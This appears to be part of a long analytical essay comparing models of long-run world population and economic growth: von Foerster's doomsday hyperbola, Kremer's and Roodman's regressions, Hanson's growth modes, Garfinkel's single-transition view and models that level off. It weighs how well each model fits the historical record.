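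Tasmania is a more useful case because neither the Tasmanians nor the mainland Australians farmed, so domesticable species cannot easily explain the gap between them. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2004 explanation. The first Tasmanians arrived about 34,000 years ago with sophisticated tools. Henrich's mathematical model suggests that their population at some point became too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. It was about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, though this figure is rough because colonial estimates of the original population ranged from 2,000 to 20,000. If Henrich is right, population size affected technology through the loss of old skills, whereas in Kremer's account it does so through the rate of new inventions. A model in which technology improves at a fixed rate set from outside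 allows for neither effect.

At least one other mechanism would produce the same ranking. The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that crowding pushes farmers to adopt more intensive methods. A longer history for each region might help separate these explanations, which differ on when technology should have advanced. Roodman considered fitting regions separately but decided the data could not support it. Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, and for the Americas McEvedy and Jones give population figures for only seven dates between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

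## How well does a single accelerating curve fit the record?

Kremer's comparison of isolated regions suggests that larger populations advance faster. If this also holds for the world as a whole, a single equation with fixed parameters, g = s · y^B, might describe the entire record. Since 1960, researchers have fitted that equation to world totals with increasingly careful statistics. Their curves fit the distant past fairly well but have repeatedly failed to fit the most recent decades.

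### The doomsday curve

In most species, crowding slows population growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued in 1960 that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can act as a larger team against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. To test this, they searched for estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, found 24, and left out any that seemed merely to copy another. They then fitted the curve

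N = K / (t_c − t)^k,

where N is population, t the date and t_c the date of the explosion. They chose the parameters by least squares, which makes the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and an explosion date of 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Since k is 1/B, their scale exponent was about 1.01, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population.

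The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. The estimates are too uncertain to support a match that close, so the fit partly reflects the smoothness of the compilers' figures.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also claimed that their method would have worked long ago. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the 2026 date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the error shrinks mostly because the later rulers lived closer to 2026. Charlemagne's 300 years and Elizabeth's 110 are each about a quarter of the time between their reigns and that date.

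According to Time's 1960 news report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster used the equation to get attention. He and his colleagues wanted governments to hold population constant, which they thought would mean cutting the birth rate by about half.

The doomsday date, 13 November, is about five weeks away. World population is about 8.3 billion and will not become infinite on or near that date.

| Year | Doomsday formula | Actual population |
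|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2019 | 23 billion | 7.6 billion |
| Early October 2026 | 1,700 billion | about 8.3 billion |

For three decades the forecast looked too low. Stuart Umpleby's website on the equation lists two follow-up articles in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. The formula's prediction overtook the actual population in about 1993, and the gap has widened since.

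Changing the parameters can postpone the explosion. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that a curve with k = 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well. But if that curve is made to pass through the 2019 population, it is about 70 per cent too high in both 1500 and 1820. It looks like a good fit mainly because the graph covers such a large range of populations.

### Kremer's regression

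Fitting a curve to population levels by date produces gaps between the data and the curve that are not independent evidence. If a plague leaves population below the curve in one century, population will probably still be below it in the next. The five-and-a-half-year margin was therefore probably too narrow.

Kremer avoided this problem by fitting growth rates instead of levels. For each pair of neighbouring dates in his series, which goes back a million years, he calculated the average annual growth rate of population. He then estimated how that rate depended on the population at the start of the interval:

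growth rate = s · P^B + δ + error.

Here P is population and δ is a constant that allows for steady growth or decline unrelated to population size. Kremer mostly assumed that income per person stayed at its Malthusian level, so population could also serve as a proxy for output.

Using data up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.112. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of an estimate should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time, and here it runs from 1.00 to 1.44. His theory says that growth should be proportional to population, or B = 1, which is at the edge of the interval. Another of his regressions gave an estimate of 1.03.

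Kremer's data stop in 1960, shortly before birth rates began to fall across the world. Stopping there makes sense for testing a theory about Malthusian conditions, but it leaves out the decades in which the theory fails. Population grew by about 1.85 per cent a year in the 1950s. With B = 1.22, the formula for the time left, 1/(B · g), puts the explosion 44 years after 1960, in about 2004. Instead, the growth rate peaked in 1968.

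### Shocks that carry forward

Roodman thinks Kremer's regression still treats historical accidents too simply. Under an accelerating equation, an accident changes later growth as well as the current level of output. Suppose the world economy is 5,000 years from exploding and B is 0.55. An invention that makes output 10 per cent larger cuts the remaining time by about 5 per cent, or about 250 years. A plague that makes output 10 per cent smaller delays the explosion by about 300 years.

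Ordinary regression cannot represent this. It applies the same equation to every gap between observations, whether 5 years or 5,000, and adds the error at the end. If the equation holds over five-year steps, it cannot also hold over ten-year steps, because a shock in the first five years changes the growth rate in the next five. The regression therefore underestimates the probability of extreme outcomes over long gaps.

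Roodman's paper dates from June 2020, although he posted it on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, and its data stop in 2019. In his equation, shocks arrive continuously:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW.

Y is GWP, and the left-hand side is its change over a very short time dt. The first term in the bracket is the accelerating growth from the earlier equation. The second, δ · Y, is usually a small loss, as when people forget skills or buildings decay. The last term adds the shocks, where dW is a random draw equally likely to be positive or negative, and σ sets how large the shocks are.

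The substitution x = Y^(−B), which gave the explosion date in the simple version, also turns this equation into one that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that financial economists later took up. Feller's solution gives the probability of any later level of output given an earlier one, however long the gap. Roodman can therefore use maximum likelihood, which means calculating how probable each figure in his series is given the previous one, multiplying the probabilities together, and looking for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the product as large as possible.

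To compare the two methods, Roodman simulated many histories from his own equation with B set to 0.552, kept 36 observations from each, and tried to recover B. Both methods were about right on average, with the regression too high by only 0.019. But the regression's estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.136 against 0.05 for maximum likelihood. Roodman acknowledges that theory guarantees this result, because he generated the histories with the equation that his method assumes. If the real economy follows some other process, his method could lose its advantage.

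### Estimates and explosion dates

Roodman fitted the equation to several versions of the GWP series and to population and income per person. The median explosion year in the table is the date by which half of the histories that start from the 2019 figure have exploded.

| Series | Start | Figures after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP, preferred | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
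| GWP | 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| GWP | 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| GWP | 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| Population | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 |
| GWP per person | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 |
| French income per person | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 |

He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are even more speculative and because language, which he thinks changed how ideas spread, developed only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. After 1950 he uses figures at ten-year intervals because yearly figures include booms and recessions. Output tends to fall back after a boom, which can make it look as if higher output slows growth, and that would push the estimate of B down.

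Under the equation fitted to the full series, an economy that starts from output in 1 million BCE has a 97.8 per cent chance of never exploding. In 99 simulated histories, output took off once and never escaped decline in the others. Roodman suggests two explanations for this strange result. We may be living in an unlikely history, the only kind in which anyone could write a paper about it, or the model may leave out something important. He thinks it surely leaves things out. For example, it omits the Malthusian balance between income and population that kept ancient economies stable.

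The curve fitted to population alone explodes much later than the one fitted to GWP, at an estimated date of 2175 with a standard error of 48 years. Its estimated B is about half of Kremer's, which used data up to 1960. The change of method probably explains little of this difference, since the regression was close to the true value on average in the simulations. The data also differ, as Roodman's series includes the six decades after 1960, when population growth first rose and then halved, and leaves out everything before 10,000 BCE.

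The curve fits income per person badly. In the record, income per person barely changes for thousands of years and then rises suddenly, and the equation can only match this with a very high B. With B that high, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. Roodman expected a poor fit because a society invests its total output, not its income per person, in further growth.

He also checked whether errors in the early figures could have produced the result. He lowered every figure by a factor that depends on its HYDE error band, which cut the earliest to 37 per cent of their original value and barely changed the latest. B fell to 0.49 and the median explosion year moved to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way gave a B of 0.62 and a median of 2043. These changes are small, but the test moves all the early figures in the same direction, so it does not cover an error at a single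 date, such as 1 CE.

The choice of series makes more difference. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, he got a B of 0.60 and a median explosion date of 2031. De Long's figures for the same period gave a B of 0.52 and a median of 2022, which has already passed. The date also depends on where the series ends. Adding the figures for 2010 and 2019 to Roodman's series moved the median from 2031 to 2047.

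### Where the curve misses

If Roodman's equation were right, the recorded figures would be spread evenly across the range of outcomes it allows, with about one in ten in each tenth of the range. Each figure's position in the range would also be unrelated to the position of the one before. The preferred fit passes the first test, perhaps only because 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. It fails the second, because successive positions are related so strongly that there would be less than a 1 per cent chance of this if the equation were correct. The fits with yearly data after 1950 fail both tests.

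Roodman's essay tests the equation more strictly by fitting it only to the data before each date and then forecasting that date. World output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, so only one simulated history in twenty grew more. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those forecasts include the earlier surprises. The four figures from 1990 on are all at low percentiles. When the equation is fitted to the whole series, each observation since 1960 is at a lower percentile than the one before.

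With output Y in billions of 1990 dollars, the fitted coefficients are s = 0.000147 and B = 0.552, so the growth rate on the fitted curve is about 0.000147 · Y^0.552. For 1 CE, when output was $78 billion, that gives 0.16 per cent a year. To show how large the misses are, the table compares the fitted rate at the start of each period with average growth over the period in Roodman's series.

| Period | Fitted growth rate at the start | Recorded average growth |
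|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 CE | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 1970–1990 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 1990–2010 | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Growth on the fitted curve speeds up within each period, so the comparison makes the curve's fit look slightly better than it is before 1820 and after 1990. The curve fits worst in the first millennium, when growth almost stopped. If we start the fitted equation from output in 1 CE, the median history explodes in the thirteenth century.

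Since 1970, GWP has risen more than fivefold, and its recorded growth has stayed at about 3.5 per cent a year. On the fitted curve, growth should have more than doubled, reaching about 7 per cent by 2019, but GWP grew by 2.9 per cent that year.

The 7 per cent is close to the 6.5 per cent that the time-left formula requires for an explosion in 2047. The fitted equation gives slightly more because it describes average growth across all possible histories, and a few very lucky ones raise the average. With the recorded 2.9 per cent, the formula puts the explosion about 63 years after 2019, in the early 2080s. Even that date assumes growth will start rising with output again, which it has not done for half a century. The reasons for the slowdown involve changes in population and research, which the equation does not include.

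A curve that misses recent growth by half still passes as a reasonable fit partly because the model allows for large shocks. Roodman chose a form for the shocks that makes the equation solvable. In this form, a typical shock is σ · Y^(B/2) as a percentage of output. With his estimates, the standard deviation of a year's shocks is about 0.5 per cent in 10,000 BCE and 10 per cent in 2019. Actual GWP growth has stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 per cent in every year since 1950. Shocks of 10 per cent make a few slow decades look like ordinary bad luck, so the data since 1990 are only mild evidence against the equation. Roodman warns that the form he chose may misstate how random economic history has been, and it clearly does for recent decades.

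In another test, he simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and the actual series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This is weaker support than it appears, because he had chosen the parameters to match that same series, and a single history that starts in the middle of the range can easily stay there for a long time.

### Growth rose with scale and with time

B is above zero by ten standard errors or more in every GWP fit, which means that growth was faster when the world economy was larger. The estimate stays between 0.43 and 0.63 whichever starting date and sampling interval Roodman uses, and shifting the early figures up or down by their error bands hardly changes it.

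It is much harder to show that growth was faster *because* the economy was larger. World output has risen almost continuously, so the economy was usually larger at later dates. Anything that sped up growth later, such as better institutions or the spread of scientific method, would produce a positive B even if size had no effect.

To separate the effect of size from the effect of date, we need periods when the economy shrank. Before 1950, Roodman's series shows output falling between neighbouring dates only once, from $198 billion in 1300 to $190 billion in 1400, because of the Black Death. If size drove growth, growth should then have slowed slightly. Instead, output grew by 0.37 per cent a year between 1400 and 1500, faster than in any earlier century. Malthusian theory can explain this, because survivors had more land each and population recovered quickly, but an equation with only one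 variable cannot. The evidence is weak, though, because Roodman takes his population figures from McEvedy and Jones up to 1400 and from Maddison from 1500 on, so some of the growth may come from the change of source.

Kremer's comparison of isolated regions deals with this problem better than any global series can, because it compares societies of different sizes at the same date. It supports an effect of population on technology, but five regions are too few to estimate B precisely or to show that the effect was equally strong in every era.

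A single process would need the same s and B from the first farmers to the present, but the fitted curve misses the data in long runs. Growth was below the curve for most of the first millennium, above it from 1820 until about 1980, and below it since then. One process with larger or longer-lasting shocks than Roodman allows could produce such runs. So could a small number of separate changes in the growth rate, each with its own cause. In either case, a curve fitted to 35 figures would pass close to the data.

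## Do a few separate jumps in growth fit the record as well?

Historians often divide the past into a few long eras, separated by the spread of farming and the industrial revolution. On this view, growth was roughly steady within each era and sped up only when people began to produce things in a new way. A smooth curve through a few dozen data points would hide such jumps.

### Hanson's growth modes

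Robin Hanson turned this idea into a model. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he kept revising until the end of 2000, treats world output as a sum of exponentials:

Y(t) = a₁·e^(g₁t) + a₂·e^(g₂t) + a₃·e^(g₃t) + a₄·e^(g₄t).

Each term is a growth mode, a part of the economy that grows at its own constant rate g, and the constant a sets its size. The growth rate of the whole economy is the average of the four rates, weighted by each mode's share of output. A fast mode can therefore grow for centuries with little effect on the economy's growth rate, until its share of output becomes large enough to raise it noticeably.

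Hanson fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output. He used De Long's figures from 10,000 BCE onwards and two population estimates for earlier dates, ten thousand people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest mode from | Rise in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 400-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | about 180-fold |
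| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | about 9-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 80-fold by 2000 |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which explodes in 2004. But he could not say what the 58-year mode was. It seems to be included only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a sum of exponentials allows, and the fit is visibly much worse without that mode.

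He therefore tried combining modes with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, which replaces x + y with (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If the power a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A higher power makes the change from one mode to the next more abrupt, and a power near zero stretches it out. Three modes are now enough, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The fitted power is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. The middle four-fifths of the rise to the farming growth rate takes about 2,400 years. The same part of the rise to the industrial rate takes about 430 years, and the change is only half complete in 2020. Both versions have eight free parameters, and the CES version, which Hanson prefers, fits slightly better.

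The data support these modes less well than the small errors suggest. The hunting mode depends on three dates, and its population estimate for 750,000 BCE is the one from Weiss that Roodman rejected. If the higher number implied by Weiss's own density and area is right, population fell by more than half before farming began, so there was no steady growth in that period. The farming mode looks steady partly because McEvedy and Jones filled long gaps in their population series with steady growth rates.

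The CES version has also matched growth poorly since Hanson published it. It implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year in 2020. De Long's allowance for better goods explains about 0.7 points of that, but recorded growth in the 2010s was only 3.5 per cent. The sum of exponentials comes closer, at 4.5 per cent before the same allowance.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to the data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and output in his series grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted 22-fold growth. The first result is impressive, but Hanson had settled on four terms after seeing the twentieth-century data.

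### A next mode that doubles output in weeks

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would differ from the present one about as much as earlier modes differed from those before them. He included one comparison from biology, the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared. In the CES version, growth sped up by a factor of about 150 to 240 at each change. Dividing the present doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, output would double about 23 times in a year, growing about six-million-fold. The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range, from about two and a half weeks to four years.

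The date of the next change is even less certain. If the industrial mode multiplies output as much as earlier modes did, the CES version puts the change in 1976, 1996 or 2072. Counting only each mode's growth after it became the largest gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson at first concluded that a change within a century was likely, but in the final version, Hanson (2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

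Two or three past changes are a tiny sample, and the figures of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks agree closely because a few fitted numbers happen to be similar. In his Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers the forecast a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern.

*Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, looks for tests of his model in prehistory. He says the model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established some 5,000 years ago. He cites finds of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and of a village-like settlement in Jordan from 20,000 years ago. Such gradual change fits continuous acceleration just as well, and it conflicts with his fitted numbers, which put most of the change to farming within 2,400 years.

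### Garfinkel's single transition

Garfinkel defends a looser version of the idea. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argues that growth rose once, over the few centuries around the industrial revolution, and that the figures for earlier periods are too poor to show any trend. He guesses that early growth was irregular, with a rough upper limit, rather than exponential.

His main test fits the equation g = s · y^B to McEvedy and Jones's population figures, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one date at a time. B is not significantly above zero until the data reach about 1750, and with data up to 1700 its confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When longer intervals get more weight, B is significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of a single observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that observation, B is again not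 significantly different from zero until around the industrial revolution.

Adding the later data does not help choose between the two views. The same regression would give a positive B even if population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by 2 per cent a year.

But failing to rule out zero does not show that B was zero. The top of Garfinkel's interval, 0.5, is within one standard error of Roodman's estimate of 0.56 for population, so the early figures fit a moderate hyperbola about as well as they fit no acceleration.

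The radiocarbon studies usually link a region's population surge to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel relied on their graphs and summary figures and did no statistical analysis of his own. Christiano objected that nobody had defined "intensive farming" independently of the surge, so researchers could date its beginning to whenever population surged. He had also simulated economies that accelerate continuously with random shocks, and found that two unrelated exponentials often fitted the results well.

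Garfinkel also used genetic estimates of past population. Another commenter explained that these measure effective population size, which depends on genetic diversity. If one tribe wipes out another and spreads over its land, total population can rise while effective population falls. Garfinkel accepted that the genetic data are probably weak evidence of total numbers. Christiano thought that continuous acceleration fit China's long population series well enough, allowing for noise.

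Growth after 1500 is easier to measure but hard to interpret. China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, largely because maize and potatoes from the Americas grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. But Garfinkel quotes estimates that income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840 and that the industrial part of the economy shrank by half. Population growth of this kind does not show that a larger population was producing more inventions.

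He gives more weight to where the industrial revolution began. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China had perhaps 30 times as many people and, by most accounts, little technical progress. If population had been the main cause, China should have been ahead. Christiano replied that a model of 12,000 years allows for random delays of about 500 years, so Britain's lead over China could be chance. That makes the model consistent with Britain's lead, but it means the model predicts almost nothing about when or where industry should have started.

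Among modern countries, growth can depend heavily on things other than the size of the economy. South Korea's economy has for much of its history grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's, because institutions held the North back. Garfinkel suspects that similar barriers, such as dependence on plants and animals for energy, held back every country before 1800. Anton Howes, a historian of the industrial revolution, added that output figures can hide such changes. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most people worked on farms.

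### Which values of B lead to an explosion?

Roodman's first objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel's paper defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1, and found little support for it. But any B above zero leads to an explosion, so rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule one out. At a growth rate of 3 per cent, the explosion is 33 years away if B is 1, 111 years away if B is 0.3 and 333 years away if B is 0.1.

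Garfinkel agreed. He had concentrated on B = 1 partly because the radiocarbon graphs are too rough to separate zero from a small positive value. He also pointed out that the two of them were asking different questions. Testing whether a growing population caused the industrial revolution requires looking at growth before it, since every theory accounts for the rise afterwards, but a forecaster has no reason to throw away the later figures.

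Roodman's other objection was that nobody can judge a fit without specifying how the errors arise. If a model is just a curve plus an error, the curve can have any shape, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the errors account for any gap between the curve and the data. The model can fail only if it also includes an assumption about the errors, such as that they are independent of one another. A long run of errors in the same direction then counts against it.

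This objection applies to Hanson as well. His method treats the gaps between data and curve as independent scatter, although he found that they mostly came from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Roodman's own equation does include a model of how its errors behave, but it fails the test. Roodman said he was open to the idea that growth rises in episodes, but he had not seen a simple theory of such episodes in which the present state of the economy determines what happens next. Hansen and Prescott's model of the switch from farms to factories has this property, but it produces only one jump.

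### The price of extra parameters

Christiano defended continuous acceleration as the simpler hypothesis. A model with more parameters can take more shapes, so it usually fits the data more closely even if its extra parts describe nothing real. Suppose we initially consider one accelerating curve and three exponential modes equally likely. We then have to divide the probability of the three modes among many possible combinations of dates and doubling times, so each combination gets only a small share. For the three modes to remain as likely as the curve, the best combination has to make the data much more probable than the curve does.

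The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for comparing models with different numbers of parameters, gives a rough idea of how much better the larger model must fit. It takes twice the natural logarithm of the probability of the data and subtracts the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. Roodman's equation has four parameters. Hanson's model has eight for its curve and needs at least one more for the size of the errors. With 36 observations, each of the five extra parameters lowers Hanson's score by about 3.6 points, or 18 in all. The data would have to be nearly 8,000 times as probable under Hanson's model as under Roodman's for the two models to score equally.

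We cannot say whether Hanson's model passes, because he gave no realistic account of his errors. The rule also assumes 36 independent observations, but many of the early figures come from the same compilers and rest on the same guesses. And the models differ most in the centuries with the least reliable figures. The table shows growth rates calculated from the parameters Hanson and Roodman published.

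| Period | Hanson's sum of exponentials | Roodman's curve, at start of period | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 CE | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.48% | 0.32% | 0.31% |

Between 1 and 1500 CE, the two models' growth rates differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. Hanson's rate is within the range that HYDE's error bands allow, and Roodman's is at the top of that range or above it, but the shocks in Roodman's model make a slow millennium possible. Christiano made the related point that the usual figures for these centuries are one of the two main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, along with the recent slowdown. Discarding those figures as unreliable would remove some support for the continuous view and also remove one of its worst misses.

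Individual jumps in the early record are no more trustworthy. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled much faster than it ever had before. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BCE, when output doubled in 1,000 years, while every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000. But the population figures for those millennia appear to come from the single speculative paragraph that Garfinkel traced.

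The data provide so little evidence that much depends on our prior beliefs. One commenter found the simplicity argument only mildly persuasive because he could name specific causes for separate jumps, while the causes of continuous growth seemed vague to him. Christiano accepted this for farming, since farmed food can overtake foraged food, but he thought the industrial revolution had too many explanations. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial societies, including energy, education, law and organised research. Christiano argued that these would produce a gradual rise unless something made all seven change together.

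Garfinkel answered that the changes were linked. In the historian Robert Allen's account, which he gave as an example, growing trade raised wages in England, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Garfinkel came to treat a single transition and a noisy hyperbola as at least comparably plausible. That seems about right, although the simplicity argument is stronger against Hanson's eight-parameter model than against Garfinkel's single transition, which makes few precise claims that could prove wrong.

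### Jumps do not imply calm

Growth that comes in jumps can still be explosive. Suppose each mode multiplies output by a factor F before the next one takes over, and the next grows G times as fast. The growth rate then rises by a factor of G whenever output rises by a factor of F, as in the hyperbolic equation with B = ln G / ln F. The three changes of mode in Hanson's sum of exponentials give B values of 0.93, 0.52 and 0.59. His modes are steps along roughly the same path that Roodman's curve follows.

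The steps can also lead to infinity. If a mode lasts for n doublings of length D, and each later mode is G times as fast, the total time is

nD · (1 + 1/G + 1/G² + …) = nD · G/(G − 1),

which is finite. With eight doublings of 15 years each and G = 100, the present mode lasts 120 years, the next one 14 months and the one after that about four days. Hanson did not carry his forecast this far, since he expected the economy to reach physical limits within a few decades. Roodman points out that, continued in this way, Hanson's exponentials produce superexponential growth after all.

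A forecaster who accepts separate jumps still has to ask whether there will be another. Garfinkel thinks that after two jumps, at least one more is probable. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such cases, would put the chance at three in four. Neither estimate includes a date. When the next jump is likely to come depends on whether we measure the time between jumps in doublings of output or in years, and two jumps are too few to show which is right. World output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820 and almost seven times between 1820 and 2019. If jumps tend to come after a certain number of doublings, as Christiano and Hanson assume, another could be close. If they tend to come after a certain number of years, a jump this century is unlikely, because the two centuries since 1820 are short compared with the millennia of farming.

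Steady growth today is not much evidence either way. In the sum of exponentials, a new mode that doubled every year and made up a thousandth of the economy would add less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth, too little to notice in the figures, but it would make up half the economy about ten years later.

The industrial revolution can be the last jump only if no faster way of running an economy is possible, or if the world never reaches the size or the technology that would set one off. Hanson suggested that new modes may need an economy of a certain minimum size. If so, growth itself brings the next one closer, unless growth stops first. One commenter on Garfinkel's review suggested that growth might stop because the world has a limited number of great inventions to make and has already made most of them. Growth would then fall towards zero instead of staying at 3 per cent. Anyone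 who expects 3 per cent to continue has to assume both that no faster mode will arrive and that the present one will not run out.

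## Do models in which growth levels off fit the record as well?

Growth can also run out because something limits it. The logistic equation introduced earlier, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in the nineteenth century, can be written as

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K),

where N is population, r the growth rate of a small population, and K the ceiling, or carrying capacity. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

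N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date at which population reaches half of K. The percentage growth rate, r(1 − N/K), falls steadily as N rises.

The long record rules out the logistic equation. World population grew by a few hundredths of a per cent a year for most of history and by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, but a logistic growth rate cannot rise, whatever the values of r and K. A model in which growth levels off can fit the record only if its growth rate rises first.

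### A hyperbola with a rounded end

The physicist Sergei Kapitza kept the hyperbola of von Foerster and his colleagues and changed its last century. On the hyperbola N = C/(t_c − t), the world adds C/(t_c − t)² people a year. Kapitza added a constant to the denominator:

dN/dt = C / ((t_c − t)² + τ²).

According to Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, Kapitza took τ to be the length of a human generation, about 45 years. Long before t_c, τ makes almost no difference. At t_c the yearly increase reaches its maximum, and after that it shrinks. Adding up the yearly increases gives

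N = (C/τ) · arccot((t_c − t)/τ),

which levels off at πC/τ. With von Foerster's value for C, 180 billion, the ceiling is about 12.6 billion people.

Kapitza predicted in 1996 that the yearly increase would peak around 2007. With that date, his formula gives 3.05 billion people for 1960 and 7.6 billion for 2023, against actual figures of 3.0 and 8.06 billion. For 1 CE it gives 90 million, less than half the usual estimates. Yakovenko rejects the formula because his own hyperbola for 1700–2000 gives a date of 2030, but the yearly increase has already peaked. This is a good argument against using Kapitza's formula with a date of 2030, but a weaker one against using it with an earlier date, which misses today's population by only about 5 per cent.

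The political scientist Rein Taagepera uses a different function for the same purpose:

N = A / [ln(B + e^((D − t)/τ))]^M.

Long before the date D, the exponential term is so large that the logarithm is almost exactly (D − t)/τ, and the curve is a hyperbola. Long after D, the exponential term vanishes and population settles at A/(ln B)^M. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) fit the function to the past 5,000 years in two phases. In the ancient phase, population reached 220 million by 1 CE and fell to 190 million by 400. The present phase then began slowly and is now approaching its own limit.

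The Loop's *World population boom and stall* treats the ancient halt in population growth as a precedent for the coming one. Population rose from about 42 million in 1000 BCE to 170 million in 250 BCE, then stagnated for some six centuries. The curves rest on 835 population estimates from 25 studies, but the compilers copied one another, so there is much less independent evidence than those numbers suggest. If the halt was real, it shows that population can level off for centuries and then accelerate again. A fitted ceiling describes the limit of one period, and the fit can't show that the limit is permanent.

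### A ceiling that people can raise

Kapitza's and Taagepera's formulas make growth depend on the calendar. Other models derive the curve from population and technology by letting the carrying capacity grow. In Golosovsky's version, the logistic equation is joined by a second one:

dK/dt = γKN.

Here γ measures how much each person adds to the growth rate of the carrying capacity. If population adjusts quickly, N stays close to K and must grow at the same rate, so dN/dt is approximately γN². This growth is hyperbolic, although population would level off if K were constant. Golosovsky points out that once γN exceeds r, the carrying capacity grows faster than people can multiply, and population grows exponentially at the rate r. The model therefore follows a hyperbola for thousands of years and then neither explodes nor levels off.

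The demographer Joel Cohen proposed a model in 1995 that does level off. As *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) describes it, each additional person raises the carrying capacity by L/N people, where N is the population and L is a constant. While N is below L, each additional person raises the capacity by more than one, so the gap between population and capacity widens and growth speeds up. Once N passes L, each additional person raises the capacity by less than one, and the gap closes.

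Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues built a family of such models for what they call the World System, the belt of connected societies across Eurasia and North Africa where most people have lived for millennia. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes one in which the ceiling is proportional to technology, and reports that it accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BCE and 1962.

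Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, replaced technology with something measurable. They used the surplus S, the part of income per person above the level m at which population neither grows nor shrinks. They set m at $440 a year. The model is

dN/dt = aSN
dS/dt = bNS
output = N(m + S).

Both right-hand sides contain N times S, so surplus per person rises by a fixed amount, about 96 cents, for every additional million people. The growth rate of population is then roughly proportional to population, so population follows a hyperbola. Total surplus, S times N, is roughly proportional to N², so it follows a squared hyperbola and grows faster.

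As it stands, this model explodes. To stop it, Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina added L, the literate share of the population, as a stand-in for education. *Analytical properties of a three-compartmental dynamical demographic model (2015)* sets out the result:

dN/dt = aNS(1 − L)
dS/dt = bNS
dL/dt = cSL(1 − L).

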